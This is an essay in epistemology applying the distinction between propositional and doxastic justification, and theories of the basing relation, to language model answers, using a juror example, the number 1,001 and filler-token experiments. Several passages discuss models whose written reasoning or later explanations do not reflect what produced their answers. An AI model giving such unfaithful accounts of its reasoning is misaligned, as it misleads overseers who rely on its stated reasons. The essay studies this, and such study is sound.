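# Propositional and Doxastic Justification and the Basing Relation for Language Model Answers

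## Having good reasons and believing because of them

Epistemologists, who study knowledge and justified belief, distinguish having good reasons to believe something from believing it because of those reasons. In *On the Relationship between Propositional and Doxastic Justification*, Turri illustrates the difference with two jurors, Miss Knowit and Miss Not, who have both paid close attention at the murder trial of a Mr. Mansour. The evidence against him is strong. He had a motive and had threatened the victim before, several eyewitnesses put him at the scene, and his fingerprints cover the weapon. Both jurors conclude that he is guilty, and he is. Miss Knowit believes this because of the evidence, while Miss Not believes it because he looks suspicious. Turri concludes that only Miss Knowit knows that Mansour is guilty.

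Miss Knowit and Miss Not would be hard to tell apart from the outside. They heard the same witnesses and cast the same vote. If the foreman asked Miss Not to defend her vote, she could cite the motive, the threats, the eyewitnesses and the fingerprints as fluently as Miss Knowit. Everything she said would be true and would support the verdict, but it would not be why she believes the verdict.

Both jurors have what philosophers call *propositional justification* for believing that Mansour is guilty. They have good enough reasons to believe it, whether or not they believe it for those reasons. A person can have propositional justification without having the belief at all. Silva and Oliveira, in *Propositional Justification and Doxastic Justification*, give the example of a person whose reliable friend Simon has told her he would be home, but who has never concluded that he is probably there.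 Only Miss Knowit has the better status, *doxastic justification* (from the Greek *doxa*, belief), which means that she believes in a justified way. Roderick Firth introduced the pair of terms in 1978, with "warrant" in place of "justification", and some writers prefer "justifiable" and "justified".

Miss Not lacks the right link between her reasons and her belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* calls this link the *basing relation*, which holds between a reason and a belief if and only if the person holds the belief for that reason. Such a reason is a *basis* of the belief. A reason, in this usage, can be a consideration that supports a proposition (the fingerprints) or a thinker's state that represents that consideration (a juror's knowledge of the fingerprints). A basis can be a bad reason, as in Miss Not's case, and a belief can have more than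 one basis.

Philosophers disagree about what the basing relation is. Causal theories require the reason to cause or sustain the belief. Doxastic theories require the person to believe that the reason is a good one for the belief, which is a *meta-belief*, a belief about one's own beliefs or reasons. Some theories require both.

Most epistemologists nevertheless agree on where basing fits. The orthodox formula is that doxastic justification is propositional justification plus basing. Spelled out, a person's belief that p is doxastically justified if and only if

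1. she has sufficient reasons to believe that p,
2. she believes that p, and
3. she bases that belief on those reasons.

Turri finds versions of the idea in half a dozen prominent epistemologists. Two of them, John Pollock and Joseph Cruz, defend the third condition by writing that "One could have a good reason at one's disposal but never make the connection." Turri himself rejects the formula, because a person can base a belief on good reasons and still use them badly. Silva and Oliveira mention a different worry, that some beliefs, perhaps including those about the position of one's own limbs, amount to knowledge without resting on any reason. Neither objection shows that Miss Not's belief is justified, because her belief does rest on a reason, and the reason is a poor one.

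A person can be sincere and still be wrong about what her belief rests on. Jonathan Schaffer, in an argument that Silva and Oliveira retell, imagines a "debasing demon" that makes people believe they have hands on the basis of a blind guess, while leaving them with the impression that they relied on what they saw. The belief is true and the visual evidence is there, and anyone who cited that evidence would do so in good faith, but the belief isn't based on it. The scenario is far-fetched, but it shows that checking a belief and the reasons stated for it can miss this failure. The same failure is possible when a language model answers a question and supplies reasons, because the answer may not rest on those reasons.

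### How a language model produces an answer

A language model is a neural network, a large system of simple numerical units, trained to predict how text continues. It works on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* describes how a model processes the words "The cat sat on the". The model first turns each token into a long list of numbers that carries information about that token alone. The lists then pass through many layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention updates every token's list with information from that token and the ones before it, so the list for "sat" might come to encode that the cat is the subject. After the last layer, the model uses the final token's list to assign a probability to every possible next token, including "mat" and "banana". After each pass, the program picks one token with a fairly high probability,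 adds it to the end of the text and runs the longer text through the network again.

During a pass, the network computes temporary numbers called *activations*. The *weights* are the lasting settings that training has produced, and they store what the model has learned.

Text that a language model has already written becomes input for everything it writes afterwards, and attention reaches only earlier tokens, not later ones. The order of reasons and answer therefore matters for basing, because the model's written reasons can influence its answer only if it writes them first.

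*Written reasoning*, also called chain of thought, is text that a model produces before its final answer. Developers train the most advanced models to write it (Millière and Buckner, *The Philosophy of Language Models*, 2026), and it lets those models solve problems with many dependent steps that no single pass can handle. The written steps can also affect the answer. Chalmers, in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), compares written reasoning to thinking out loud, where what a person has said feeds back into her reasoning. According to *How do LLMs give truthful answers?*, a post on the Alignment Forum, immediate answers typically derive from what people wrote in similar documents in the training text, whereas steps written first are more likely to determine the answer.

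"More likely" is the right strength for the claim. When a person works through a proof on paper, each line is a key input to the next, but Millière and Buckner point out that this need not be true of the lines a model writes. The tokens are in the model's input, but the network may make little use of what they mean, just as Miss Not heard every witness but judged by the defendant's face.

A *later explanation* gives reasons for an answer that the model has already stated, so it cannot have caused that answer. At best it describes something that did, such as a calculation in the activations while the model was producing the answer. At worst the network constructs a justification from scratch, with the answer among its inputs. According to *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026), a model asked why it answered as it did gives a justification at the level of content, meaning reasons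 that would make sense of the answer if they were true, rather than a trace of the activations. The paper does not treat this as a special defect, since people cannot inspect the workings of their brains either. That is fair, but it does not settle whether the answer was based on those reasons, since neither juror can inspect her neurons and yet only one of them believes on the evidence.

*Faithfulness* is the degree to which written reasons represent the process that produced the answer. The term applies to both written reasoning and later explanations. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) describes a lack of faithfulness when it recounts earlier findings of reasoning traces that "do not reflect their actual inference process".

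### The number 1,001

Suppose someone asks a model whether 1,001 is prime, and the model answers "No" and then writes that 1,001 = 7 × 11 × 13. The equation is correct (7 × 11 is 77, and 77 × 13 is 1,001), and it is a conclusive reason for the answer, since a prime number has no divisors except 1 and itself.

The network could have arrived at "No" in at least three ways, and the user would read the same text in each case. It might have factored the number, so that information about the divisors was present in the activations before the "No" and led to it. It might have memorized the statement that 1,001 is not prime from its training text and reproduced it without doing any arithmetic. Or it might have learned a false rule about digits, such as that no number beginning and ending with 1 is prime. The prime number 101 refutes that rule, but the rule gives the right answer for 1,001.

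The model resembles Miss Knowit if the factorization produced its "No", and Miss Not if the digit rule did. In the second case, the factorization may still be stored in the weights and available for the explanation, even though the model didn't use it to produce the answer, just as Miss Not had the trial evidence in mind but based her belief on suspicion. The case is harder to classify if the model answered from memory. A person who remembers from school that 1,001 is not prime has a respectable basis for believing it, but that basis is different from the factorization, and it would be wrong to take the equation as the reason the model said "No".

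The difference matters in practice when a model is asked the same question about 1,021, which is prime. A model that competently looks for divisors will find none, but one that follows the digit rule will again answer "No", this time falsely, and may well give an explanation that sounds just as good. Millière and Buckner warn against taking success on tests at face value, because a model can be right for the wrong reasons, and small changes to a problem may reveal this.

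The example also shows that an explanation's faithfulness is separate from the quality of its reasons. If the digit rule produced the "No", the equation is a true and conclusive reason but an unfaithful explanation. Had the model written that 1,001 cannot be prime because it begins and ends with 1, its explanation would have been faithful but mathematically wrong. If the model writes the factorization before the "No", the equation is among the inputs to the answer and could have caused it, which was impossible in the original order. The digit rule could still have produced the answer instead.

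### Whether the answer expresses a belief

The basing relation holds between reasons and beliefs, so the comparison with the jurors assumes that a model's answer expresses something enough like a belief for the question of its basis to arise. With people, the step from answer to belief is easy. *Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) explains this step through a puzzle of G. E. Moore's. The sentence "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" may be true, but nobody can sensibly assert it, because to assert something is to vouch for one's own belief in it. Philosophers dispute whether a language model can assert anything, so for a model the step has to be assumed. The assumption is fairly modest. It requires a state that represents 1,001 as not prime, that the "No" expresses, and that other states of the model could have produced. The model need not be conscious or hold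 a settled view of 1,001 from one conversation to the next.

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever defend far more than this. As Millière and Buckner summarize their argument, people rightly say that models answer questions, and answering makes sense only against a background of beliefs and intentions. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, argue that a belief is a state that is defective if it is false. On their view, a network trained only to predict text has no beliefs, but one that developers then train for truthfulness, as they do with some chatbots, can have them. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, add behavioral evidence that in the most capable models, a single inferred number, read as a degree of belief, predicts the responses to 16 different prompts about the same case. They leave open whether being predictable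 in this way is all there is to believing. Goldstein and Levinstein accept that models represent the world internally but regard full beliefs as unproven, chiefly because slight rewording of a prompt can change what a model does. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, holds that the word "belief" fits better the more a model belongs to a larger system that acts. Emily Bender and her colleagues, among others, reject such talk outright as a projection of human traits onto a predictor of text. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* presents the most radical version of this rejection, on which the "No" is not about 1,001 if words need a speaker's intentions to have meaning and models have no intentions.

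A good part of the question remains even if we reject the assumption that language models have beliefs. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, says that a system has "quasi-beliefs" if its behavior can be interpreted in terms of beliefs, whether or not it really believes anything, and we can ask what a quasi-belief is based on. Chacón Sartori (2026) applies the basing relation to language models in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* and concludes that they lack it. He too takes his findings to matter even if epistemic terms apply to models only "as-if". Someone who rejects even quasi-beliefs and as-if terms can still ask whether the factorization helped to produce the "No". This is a causal question about a network whose activations researchers can read and alter, and its answer doesn't depend on what beliefs are. But without a belief, there would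 be nothing to evaluate as doxastically justified, and a theory on which basing requires a meta-belief would have nothing to apply to.

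## Causal theories of basing

The evidence led Miss Knowit, but not Miss Not, to believe that Mansour was guilty. On the basic causal account of basing, which generalizes from this difference, a belief is based on a reason if and only if the reason causes the belief, either by producing it or by keeping it in place. "She believes it because of the fingerprints" is then an ordinary causal statement, like "the window broke because of the stone".

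Donald Davidson argued in 1963 that people act for the reasons that cause their actions. Moore (2023), in *Can the Epistemic Basing Relation be a Brain Process?*, illustrates the idea with a coach who has two reasons to put his daughter in the game: it is her turn, and he wants her to score the winning goal. He never plays favorites, so he puts her in only because it is her turn. Both reasons support the decision, so we can't tell which one he acted on from how good the reasons are. On Davidson's view, he acted on the one that caused him to put her in. According to Sylvan's survey *Epistemic Reasons II* (2016), most theories of basing likewise hold that people believe for the reasons that cause their beliefs.

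Korcz (1997), in *Recent Work On The Basing Relation*, points out that the causal account concerns only the connection between a reason and a belief, not what makes a reason good enough to justify the belief. Because a reason can cause a belief by accident, through a deviant causal chain, causal theorists require it to cause the belief "in an appropriate way". Keith Lehrer rejects the account, using the case of a superstitious lawyer to argue that a belief can be based on a reason that does not cause it.

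Paul Moser's 1989 version adds a requirement about the thinker's grasp of the reason. On his account, a person's belief that P is based on a justifying reason Q if and only if his believing Q and his associating P with Q both sustain that belief in a nondeviant way. To associate P with Q, he must at some time have been directly aware that Q supports P, and that awareness must dispose him to attend to Q whenever he attends only to his evidence for P. The awareness need not be a thought. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares it to being aware of one's thirst before thinking "I'm thirsty".

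Korcz objects that this association condition excludes too much. Someone who reads in an astronomy textbook that the sun has spots may realize only later that his belief was based all along on the textbook's reliability. Korcz also imagines a bar that gives its patrons subliminal messages about hot pretzels. He argues that a patron who responds reliably to such messages might know that the bar sells pretzels without ever having been aware of her reason. I find the textbook case stronger, because one can easily deny that subliminal messages give anyone knowledge, whereas nearly everything people learn by reading rests on assumptions they never consider.

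A language model could satisfy part of Moser's condition. If someone asks a model for evidence that 1,001 is not prime and it produces 7 × 11 × 13, it has something like the disposition he describes. But Miss Not could cite the fingerprints too, so the disposition shows only that a reason is available. Moser also requires awareness, which is harder to test for, and anyone who doubts that models are aware of anything must conclude that no model's answer has a basis in his sense.

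### Causes that start a belief and causes that sustain it

The reason that sustains a belief need not be what originally caused it. Suppose Miss Not first believes that Mansour is guilty out of suspicion, then goes over the evidence again after the trial and comes to believe it because of the fingerprints. Her belief now has a good basis. Sylvan rejects the view that a belief's basis is always its original cause, because people can lose old bases and gain new ones.

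Forgotten evidence is a problem for the opposite view, that only sustaining causes count. In Alvin Goldman's example, Sally reads in the *New York Times* that broccoli is healthy. Two years later she still believes it but can't recall where she learned it. The article no longer sustains her belief, yet she seems justified in holding it. One could say that the belief is still based on the article, but this means accepting that a belief can be based on something the person no longer possesses. Or one could say that its basis has changed. If challenged, Sally might reason that she feels sure about broccoli and that such feelings have usually proved right. That is a respectable reason, but she may not have thought of it until someone asked.

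A model that answers "No" from memory when asked whether 1,001 is prime is in a position like Sally's. During training, a program compared the network's predictions for a passage about 1,001 with the actual words and adjusted the weights. The model doesn't have that passage when it answers, and its answer would stay the same if every copy disappeared, because the weights now sustain the tendency to give it. But Sally read the article, understood it and believed it on that basis, whereas the passage affected the network through an outside procedure, and it is doubtful that the network ever believed anything because of what the passage said. So even if original causes count as bases, the model's answer may not have one.

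If the answer instead has a present reason, the best candidate is a state in the activations that works like Sally's feeling of being sure. Such a state would indicate that the information is dependable and affect whether the model answers flatly or hedges. Three other candidates don't work as reasons. The user's question helps to cause the "No" but doesn't support it. The weights sustain the tendency to answer "No", but they are only settings and don't count for or against anything. The stored information that 1,001 is not prime is the belief whose basis we are looking for, so it can't be that basis.

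Such a state is possible. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024) reports that activations can be used to predict better than chance whether statements are true, which suggests they contain information about truth. But a researcher may be able to read information that the network doesn't use. If nothing in the model plays this role, a causal theorist should say that the remembered "No" has causes but no present basis. The answer could still be reliable, since most texts that mention the number may well be right about it.

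### McCain's three conditions

*The interventionist account of causation and the basing relation* (McCain 2011) gives the most detailed causal theory. It starts from the idea that X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y. An intervention is an idealized experiment that sets X to a new value, suspends X's usual causes, and affects Y only through X.

McCain uses a fire to explain two kinds of cause. An agent plants an incendiary device in a room full of oxygen, but the device malfunctions. Meanwhile, the wiring short-circuits, and the spark starts a fire.

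- A *direct cause* can make a difference to the effect while everything else stays fixed at some setting. The short circuit is not a direct cause of the fire, because it works only through the spark. Once we fix whether there is a spark, changing the wiring does nothing. The device is a direct cause in this sense, since in a room with oxygen and no spark, whether it worked would decide whether there was a fire.
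- An *actual cause* made a difference in what really happened. The short circuit is an actual cause, since without it there would have been no fire. The broken device is not.

A belief is based on a set of reasons at a given time, in the sense that doxastic justification requires, if and only if

1. each of the reasons is a direct cause of the belief,
2. each of them is an actual cause of the belief, and
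3. the reasons would still be enough to produce or sustain the belief if its other direct causes were absent.

The third condition deals with mixed motives. McCain imagines a woman who has good reasons for a belief but also badly wants it to be true. Her belief is overdetermined, because either the reasons or the wishful thinking would have been enough on its own. If we removed only the reasons, the belief would remain, and we would wrongly conclude that they had no effect. McCain's definition of an actual cause lets us first remove the wishful thinking, since the belief survives without it, and then remove the reasons. The belief then disappears, so it is based on her reasons, even though wishful thinking also influenced it.

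To apply the conditions to the model's "No" about 1,001, suppose the answer has two possible causes, the false digit rule and a state that represents the factorization. If only the factorization is active, removing it removes the "No", and all three conditions hold. If the digit rule produces the "No" while the factorization stays unused in the weights, the factorization is like the broken device. It might have produced the answer if the rule had been absent, but it is not an actual cause. If both are active and either would suffice, the answer is based on the factorization, as Sally's belief is based on her reasons.

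In a fourth possible case, both are active but neither is strong enough alone to produce the "No". The factorization is then a direct and actual cause, and McCain would count it as part of the answer's basis in a weaker, general sense. But it fails the third condition, because the model would not answer "No" without the digit rule. A model's answer could therefore be caused in part by a true and relevant reason and still fall short of what doxastic justification requires.

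Whether a cause is direct depends on which variables we consider. Flowerree argues in *Infection and Directness in the Interventionist Account of the Basing Relation* that evidence is never a direct cause of belief. Evidence makes something seem true to a person, and she is disposed to believe what seems true. If we fix both the seeming and the disposition, changing the evidence no longer changes the belief. The problem is worse for a network if we treat each layer as a variable, because once we fix the last layer's activations, changing anything before them has no effect on the answer.

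McCain's variables are mostly mental states, such as beliefs, perceptions and desires. This deals with the layers, since passing from one layer to the next need not be a step in thought. It doesn't fully answer Flowerree, because a seeming is itself a mental state. McCain would have to deny that ordinary inference involves a separate seeming between evidence and belief, which is plausible in some cases but hardly obvious in all.

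### Why basing is not transitive on McCain's account

A relation is transitive if it carries over along a chain, as "taller than" does. Basing is not transitive on McCain's account, which requires a basis to be a direct cause of the belief. Suppose a person infers from 1,001 = 7 × 143 that 7 divides 1,001, and from this that 1,001 is not prime. The equation affects her final belief only through her belief that 7 divides 1,001, so the final belief is not based on the equation.

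This sounds wrong, because she would naturally cite the equation if someone asked why 1,001 isn't prime. Marshall Swain's theory, by contrast, also counts reasons for one's reasons as bases. McCain replies that the final belief still *depends* on the equation. The final belief can be doxastically justified only if it is based on a doxastically justified belief about 7, and the belief about 7 needs a basis such as the equation to be doxastically justified. The reply preserves the equation's importance for justification but departs from how people ordinarily talk about their reasons.

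Flowerree thinks the reply creates a new problem. She imagines that a lightning strike causes Ann to believe that there is a lottery ticket at her feet and that, if there is, the lottery is rigged in her favor. Ann infers that the lottery is rigged. Her conclusion meets the three conditions, but it isn't justified, because she inferred it from beliefs that the lightning caused. McCain can exclude the case by requiring those beliefs to be justified too. Flowerree objects that this explains justification partly in terms of justification, and that if every justified belief must rest on another, the chain never ends. The chain can end, however, if some beliefs rest on experience, which needs no justification. McCain himself gives the example of a person who believes there is a red patch because she sees one.

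A looser reading of "direct" would restore transitivity in many cases. The introduction to Syndicate's *A Theory of Evidence and Well-Founded Belief*, a symposium on McCain's 2014 book, first explains that evidence causes a belief directly if the causal route doesn't pass through irrelevant mental states. The belief that 7 divides 1,001 is relevant, so on that reading it wouldn't make the link from the equation to the conclusion indirect. McCain's formal definition is stricter and excludes any route that runs only through another mental state in the set.

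### Early steps of written reasoning

Suppose a model writes "1,001 = 7 × 143", then "So 7 divides 1,001", and then answers "No". In the person's inference, the equation affected the conclusion only through the belief about 7. In a model, it may also affect the answer directly. Nearly all language models are *transformers*, networks built around attention, and a transformer can draw on both sentences when it writes its answer. If we kept the second sentence fixed and changed the first, the probability of "No" might still change. If it did, the equation would be a direct cause of the answer, taking sentences as the variables. An early step can therefore meet McCain's first condition, although the network may not use it.

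Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, tried to measure such direct effects by blocking attention to one sentence and recording how the probabilities of the words in later sentences changed. In one example, a model calculated how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first proposed 20 and later found the right answer, 19. Its decision in sentence 12 to recheck its proposal markedly affected sentence 66, where it explained why 20 was wrong. The effect is direct only at the level of sentences, since the activations at the words in between could still carry information from sentence 12. Blocking attention also puts the network in an unnatural condition, as Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge.

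Direct influence doesn't show that one sentence was a reason for another. In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) mapped which steps in a model's written reasoning follow from or otherwise respond to which earlier ones. They then tested whether the attention-blocking measure could recover these links in solutions to competition mathematics problems. It did not do significantly better than picking the nearest earlier steps, so a high score is weak evidence of basing. The model's steps may influence one another in ways that aren't visible in the text, or the measure may mostly pick up distance.

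There is also reason to doubt that early steps usually act directly on the answer. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) hypothesizes that a model reading a finished chain of reasoning mainly follows an explicit statement such as "the answer is X" and gives less weight to the preceding calculation. The calculation could still have produced that statement. On McCain's account, the final answer would then depend on the calculation without being based on it, and the answer's immediate basis would be a sentence that merely states the same answer.

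### What in a model could be a reason

A written sentence is the easiest candidate to find for the basis of a model's answer, but it can affect the answer only if the model's activations represent it in some way, just as notes in a juror's notebook affect her verdict only if she reads them. On a causal account, this holds even if we reserve the word "reason" for the fact that 7 divides 1,001, because a fact about numbers can influence an answer only through a state that represents it.

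An activation pattern can cause an answer, but when described only as a list of numbers, it doesn't support any conclusion. To treat it as a reason, we need to describe it in something like psychological terms, such as representing that 7 divides 1,001. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) takes seriously the possibility that models represent whether sentences are true and that these representations help guide what they write. The paper concludes that if no such representations exist, there is probably little use in attributing beliefs to models.

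Moore defends a strict version of the demand for psychological terms. He gives four arguments that a belief can be based only on mental states, never on brain processes as such.

1. Reasons have content and stand in logical relations. That Socrates is human and that humans are mortal together support the conclusion that he is mortal. Charged particles flowing into a neuron don't support anything.
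2. People have access to their reasons and can usually state them when asked, but they can't find the relevant neurons by introspection.
3. People can revise their reasons by thinking about them, but they can't directly decide when a neuron fires.
4. When a tumor, a drug or a meddling neuroscientist causes a belief, the belief is badly based even if the person happens to have good reasons for it, because those reasons didn't cause it. Ordinary brain processes, considered only as physical processes, aren't reasons either, so a belief that they cause instead of the reasons is badly based too.

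Moore still accepts that reasons may exist *in* brain processes, or even be identical with them, as long as they cause the belief because of what makes them reasons. This weakens the fourth argument as applied to ordinary brains. A tumor can cause the belief whatever the person's reasons are, but in a healthy brain, different reasons would normally mean different brain processes and often a different belief. The brain process therefore need not be an alternative to the reason as the cause of the belief.

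The arguments from access and revision are also limited. Moore grants that some beliefs rest on unconscious reasons, and requires only that a person could in principle become aware of those reasons. Anyone who accepts the pretzel case would reject even this requirement. People can't inspect their neurons either, so the question for a model would be whether it can report and reconsider what its activations represent.

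The argument from content is the strongest, and it carries over to language models. An activation pattern that causes a model to answer "No" when asked whether 1,001 is prime could be a reason for that answer if it represents that 7 divides 1,001 and causes the answer because it represents this. Causing the answer is not enough by itself. If a researcher replaced the pattern with one representing that 11 divides 1,001, the answer should stay the same, since 11 is also a divisor. If the new pattern instead represented that 1,001 has no divisors except 1 and itself, the answer should change to "Yes", unless something else keeps it at "No".

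The digit rule could pass a similar test and be a real but bad basis, like Miss Not's suspicion. The network might instead have only a learned link between the characters "1,001" and the word "No", with no state that represents anything about divisors, digits or the reliability of what it has learned. On Moore's view, the answer would then have a cause but no basis.

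## Deviant causal chains in minds and networks

A reason can cause a belief without being its basis. In an example of Alvin Plantinga's, a man sees Sylvia and believes that he sees her. This belief rattles him so much that he drops his cup of tea and scalds his leg, and he then believes that his leg hurts. The first belief helped cause the second, but it isn't his reason for holding it. Philosophers call this kind of causal connection a *deviant causal chain*.

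A belief can be based on a bad reason, so the example can't be explained just by the fact that seeing Sylvia is no evidence that one's leg hurts. A good reason can also cause a belief by a strange route. In *A Doxastic-Causal Theory of Epistemic Basing*, Ye describes someone who thinks that the room is hot and that this supports the conclusion that he is perspiring. These two thoughts excite him so that he perspires, and he then believes that he is perspiring. The heat is a decent reason for this belief and helped to cause it, but he doesn't hold the belief for that reason.

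Causal theorists therefore say that a reason must cause the belief in the right way, but they need to explain what that way is. Defining it as "the way that makes the reason a basis" would assume what the theory was supposed to explain. The wrong ways also have no obvious common feature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions glitches in the brain, wandering thoughts, wishful thinking and strong emotions.

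### Four repairs

To exclude deviant causal chains, McCain counts only direct causes as bases. The man's belief about Sylvia affects his belief about his leg only through the spilled tea and the pain, so the belief about his leg is based on the pain alone. This restriction means that basing is no longer transitive, which is why Ye finds the directness requirement too strong.

Requiring a basis to be a direct cause also fails to exclude some deviant causes. Ye imagines a person who believes that all humans are mortal but doesn't see what this has to do with him. A glitch in his brain then makes this belief cause him to believe that he is mortal. If no other mental state comes between the two beliefs, the first is a direct cause of the second, and McCain's account can treat it as a basis.

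Korcz suggested in 2000 that the whole causal path must lie inside the thinker's cognitive structure, though his full theory also gives a role to meta-beliefs. On this proposal, the chain from Sylvia to the leg is deviant because the teacup and the scald lie outside that structure. Ye objects that neurons lie outside it too, although their firing is part of every ordinary inference. This objection isn't convincing, because the firing of neurons, unlike the spilling of tea, may be what an inference consists of.

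In a better counterexample, the sight of Sylvia makes the man think of her brother, and he then remembers that the brother's birthday is today. Every link is in his mind, but seeing Sylvia is not his reason for believing that it is the brother's birthday. In the other direction, a person who multiplies two large numbers on paper relies on ink marks outside her head, but her belief about the product is still based on her calculation.

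In *Believing For a Reason*, Turri proposes that a reason is a basis for a belief if and only if its causing the belief manifests at least some of the person's cognitive traits. A cognitive trait is a disposition or habit of forming or sustaining beliefs in certain circumstances, such as taking experience at face value or trusting what others say. The man manifests such a trait when his pain leads him to believe that his leg hurts, but the whole causal relation from seeing Sylvia to that belief doesn't manifest one.

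Ye replies with the example of Joe, who always runs when he believes he is late for class, and who always believes he is running when he is. Joe therefore has a reliable habit of believing that he is running whenever he believes he is late, but his lateness is not his reason for believing that he is running. Turri could say that this habit isn't cognitive because it depends on Joe moving his body. That seems right about Joe, but it relies on Korcz's distinction between what happens inside and outside the mind, and the calculation on paper also happens partly outside the mind.

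Ye's own repair adds a condition on why the reason causes the belief, rather than on the causal path between them. On this account, a belief that p is based on a reason R if and only if R causes the belief, and does so because the person believes that R supports p. Ye illustrates the second condition with a computer mouse. Clicking the mouse is the *triggering cause* of the cursor's movement, while whatever set up the hardware and software is the *structuring cause*, which explains why clicking has that effect. Similarly, R triggers the belief that p, and the person's belief that R supports p explains why R has that effect on them. The account excludes the case of the man with the scalded leg because he doesn't believe that seeing Sylvia supports the conclusion that his leg hurts.

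Ye uses the hot room to argue that it isn't enough for the reason and the belief about support to cause the conclusion side by side. But a small change to the example creates a problem for Ye's own account too. Suppose the man dreads perspiring in company, so the thought of the heat excites him only because he believes it supports the conclusion that he is perspiring. His belief about support now explains why the thought of the heat led to his conclusion, but the causal chain is as deviant as before. Ye could require the belief about support to explain this "in the right way", but that is the phrase that needed explaining in the first place.

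Wishful thinking raises a further difficulty, because it seems possible for someone to believe something because she hopes it is true while admitting that her hope is no evidence for it. Ye denies that hope could be the basis of such a belief, arguing that if it could, a person could equally base a belief on something she takes to count against it. That doesn't follow, because it is much easier to be moved by something irrelevant than by something one regards as contrary evidence.

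### Three deviant routes to "No"

Suppose someone asks a language model whether 1,001 is prime, and the model writes "1,001 = 7 × 11 × 13" before it answers "No". Suppose also that the equation made "No" more likely. The equation is a conclusive reason for the answer and one of its causes, but it could have had this effect in at least three ways that have nothing to do with divisors:

- In the training text, multiplication signs often came shortly before "No" in answers to questions about primes, and the network learned to follow the signs.
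- The equation gave the network more tokens to process before answering, and therefore more computation. A row of dots would have helped as much.
- The network had already settled on "No" because of the false digit rule. The equation repeats "1,001", and the repetition strengthened the effect of the rule.

This case involves no mishap like the spilled tea. The equation leads to the answer through its signs, its length or its first few digits, and none of these features makes it a reason for that answer. A juror who believes an expert witness because of his confident voice is in a similar position, even if the testimony was excellent.

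### Experiments with filler tokens

Researchers have tested the second route by giving models *filler tokens*, which carry no information about the question, and having them answer without any written reasoning. If the answers improve, the filler's content cannot explain the improvement.

Ryan Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (December 2025) notes that earlier tests had found no benefit from filler tokens in models released before 2024. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) had shown that small transformers could learn to use filler, but only with training designed for the task, according to *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Verdun and Marks, 2026).

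Greenblatt gave newer models 907 fairly easy competition math problems and made them answer immediately. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45% of the problems with no added text, 51% when the numbers from 1 to 300 followed each problem, 50% with rows of dots, and 51% with 300 words of "lorem ipsum" dummy text. It also solved 51% when each problem was stated five times instead of once. This result is relevant to the third route because repetition can change a model's answer without adding a new reason.

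Only some models showed the effect. On generated arithmetic problems, counting to 100 raised Opus 4.5's score from 47% to 59%, but GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3 showed no significant gain. Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 53% to 32% with filler, although it rose to 68% when the prompt repeated the problem ten times.

Brauer and colleagues studied the internals of two open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. One task was to add a number to a remembered fact, as in "the age at which Mozart died plus 93". DeepSeek V3 got 54% of these sums right without filler and about 72% with 100 to 500 dots, numbers or letters as filler. On chains of equations with arbitrary variable names, filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. Scrambled numbers and letters helped less than ordered ones, and filler placed before the question did not help.

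They then read the activations at the filler positions with a *logit lens*, which treats activations from an earlier layer as if they came from the last one and shows which tokens they would make most likely. When a question asked for the sum of two numbers the model had to recall, the first number appeared at the early dots and the second at later ones. The total appeared in the last layers, just before the answer. When DeepSeek V3 answered wrongly, the two numbers still appeared but the total didn't, so the model had recalled the numbers but failed to add them.

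To test whether the network uses these numbers, Brauer and colleagues also transplanted activations between 500 pairs of questions that had the same number to add but different facts. At the positions of 100 dots, they replaced the stored values that later tokens read through attention with those from the partner question. The partner's answer rose from 96th to 11th place in the model's ranking, and the model gave that answer in 13% of the pairs. In questions with two facts, transplanting only the 12 positions where the first number was most readable produced 93% of the shift caused by transplanting the whole row of dots.

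These transplants are good evidence that activations at the dots represented intermediate results and influenced the answer. The influence was partial, since most transplants did not make the model give the partner's answer. On a causal theory, the dots themselves are not a reason for the answer, but the intermediate results may well be a basis for it.

Filler can help in ways other than allowing more computation about the question. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested 17 kinds of filler, including digits of pi and names of animals, on the model Qwen3-235B. In four-digit multiplication, the kinds that did the most harm when the prompt contained no worked examples helped most when it contained five or ten. Without examples, some of the gain remained even when the researchers stopped the filler positions from attending to any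 earlier text. The network could not have been working on the question at those positions, because no information about it reached them. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that the filler may instead have changed how attention was distributed or the positions of the later tokens.

Greenblatt compared 13 models, using the numbers from 1 to 100 as filler. Opus 4.5 gained 11 percentage points in arithmetic and 10 in multiplication, while DeepSeek V3.2 gained 7 points in multiplication and nothing in arithmetic. GLM-5 showed no significant gain in either. It isn't clear which models benefit most. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) found larger gains in smaller models, whereas the weakest models in Greenblatt's comparison gained little or nothing. The two studies used different tasks, which may explain the difference.

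Filler experiments therefore show that text can improve a model's answers regardless of its content, but they don't show that factorizations usually help in this way. A better control for 1,001 would be "1,001 = 1 × 1 × 1,001". It is true, has two multiplication signs, repeats the number and is about as long as the real factorization, but it gives no reason to answer "No". If it made "No" just as likely as the real factorization does, the divisors 7, 11 and 13 contributed nothing.

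### What the repairs imply for a network

The four repairs disagree about whether the three routes to "No" are deviant.

| What the repair requires | Multiplication signs | Extra computation | Repeated digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A direct cause | Deviant if the equation's meaning is a separate variable | Deviant | Deviant if the equation's meaning is a separate variable |
| A path inside the cognitive structure | Not deviant if written text counts as inside | Not deviant if written text counts as inside | Not deviant if written text counts as inside |
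| The manifestation of a cognitive trait | Not deviant | Unclear | Not deviant |
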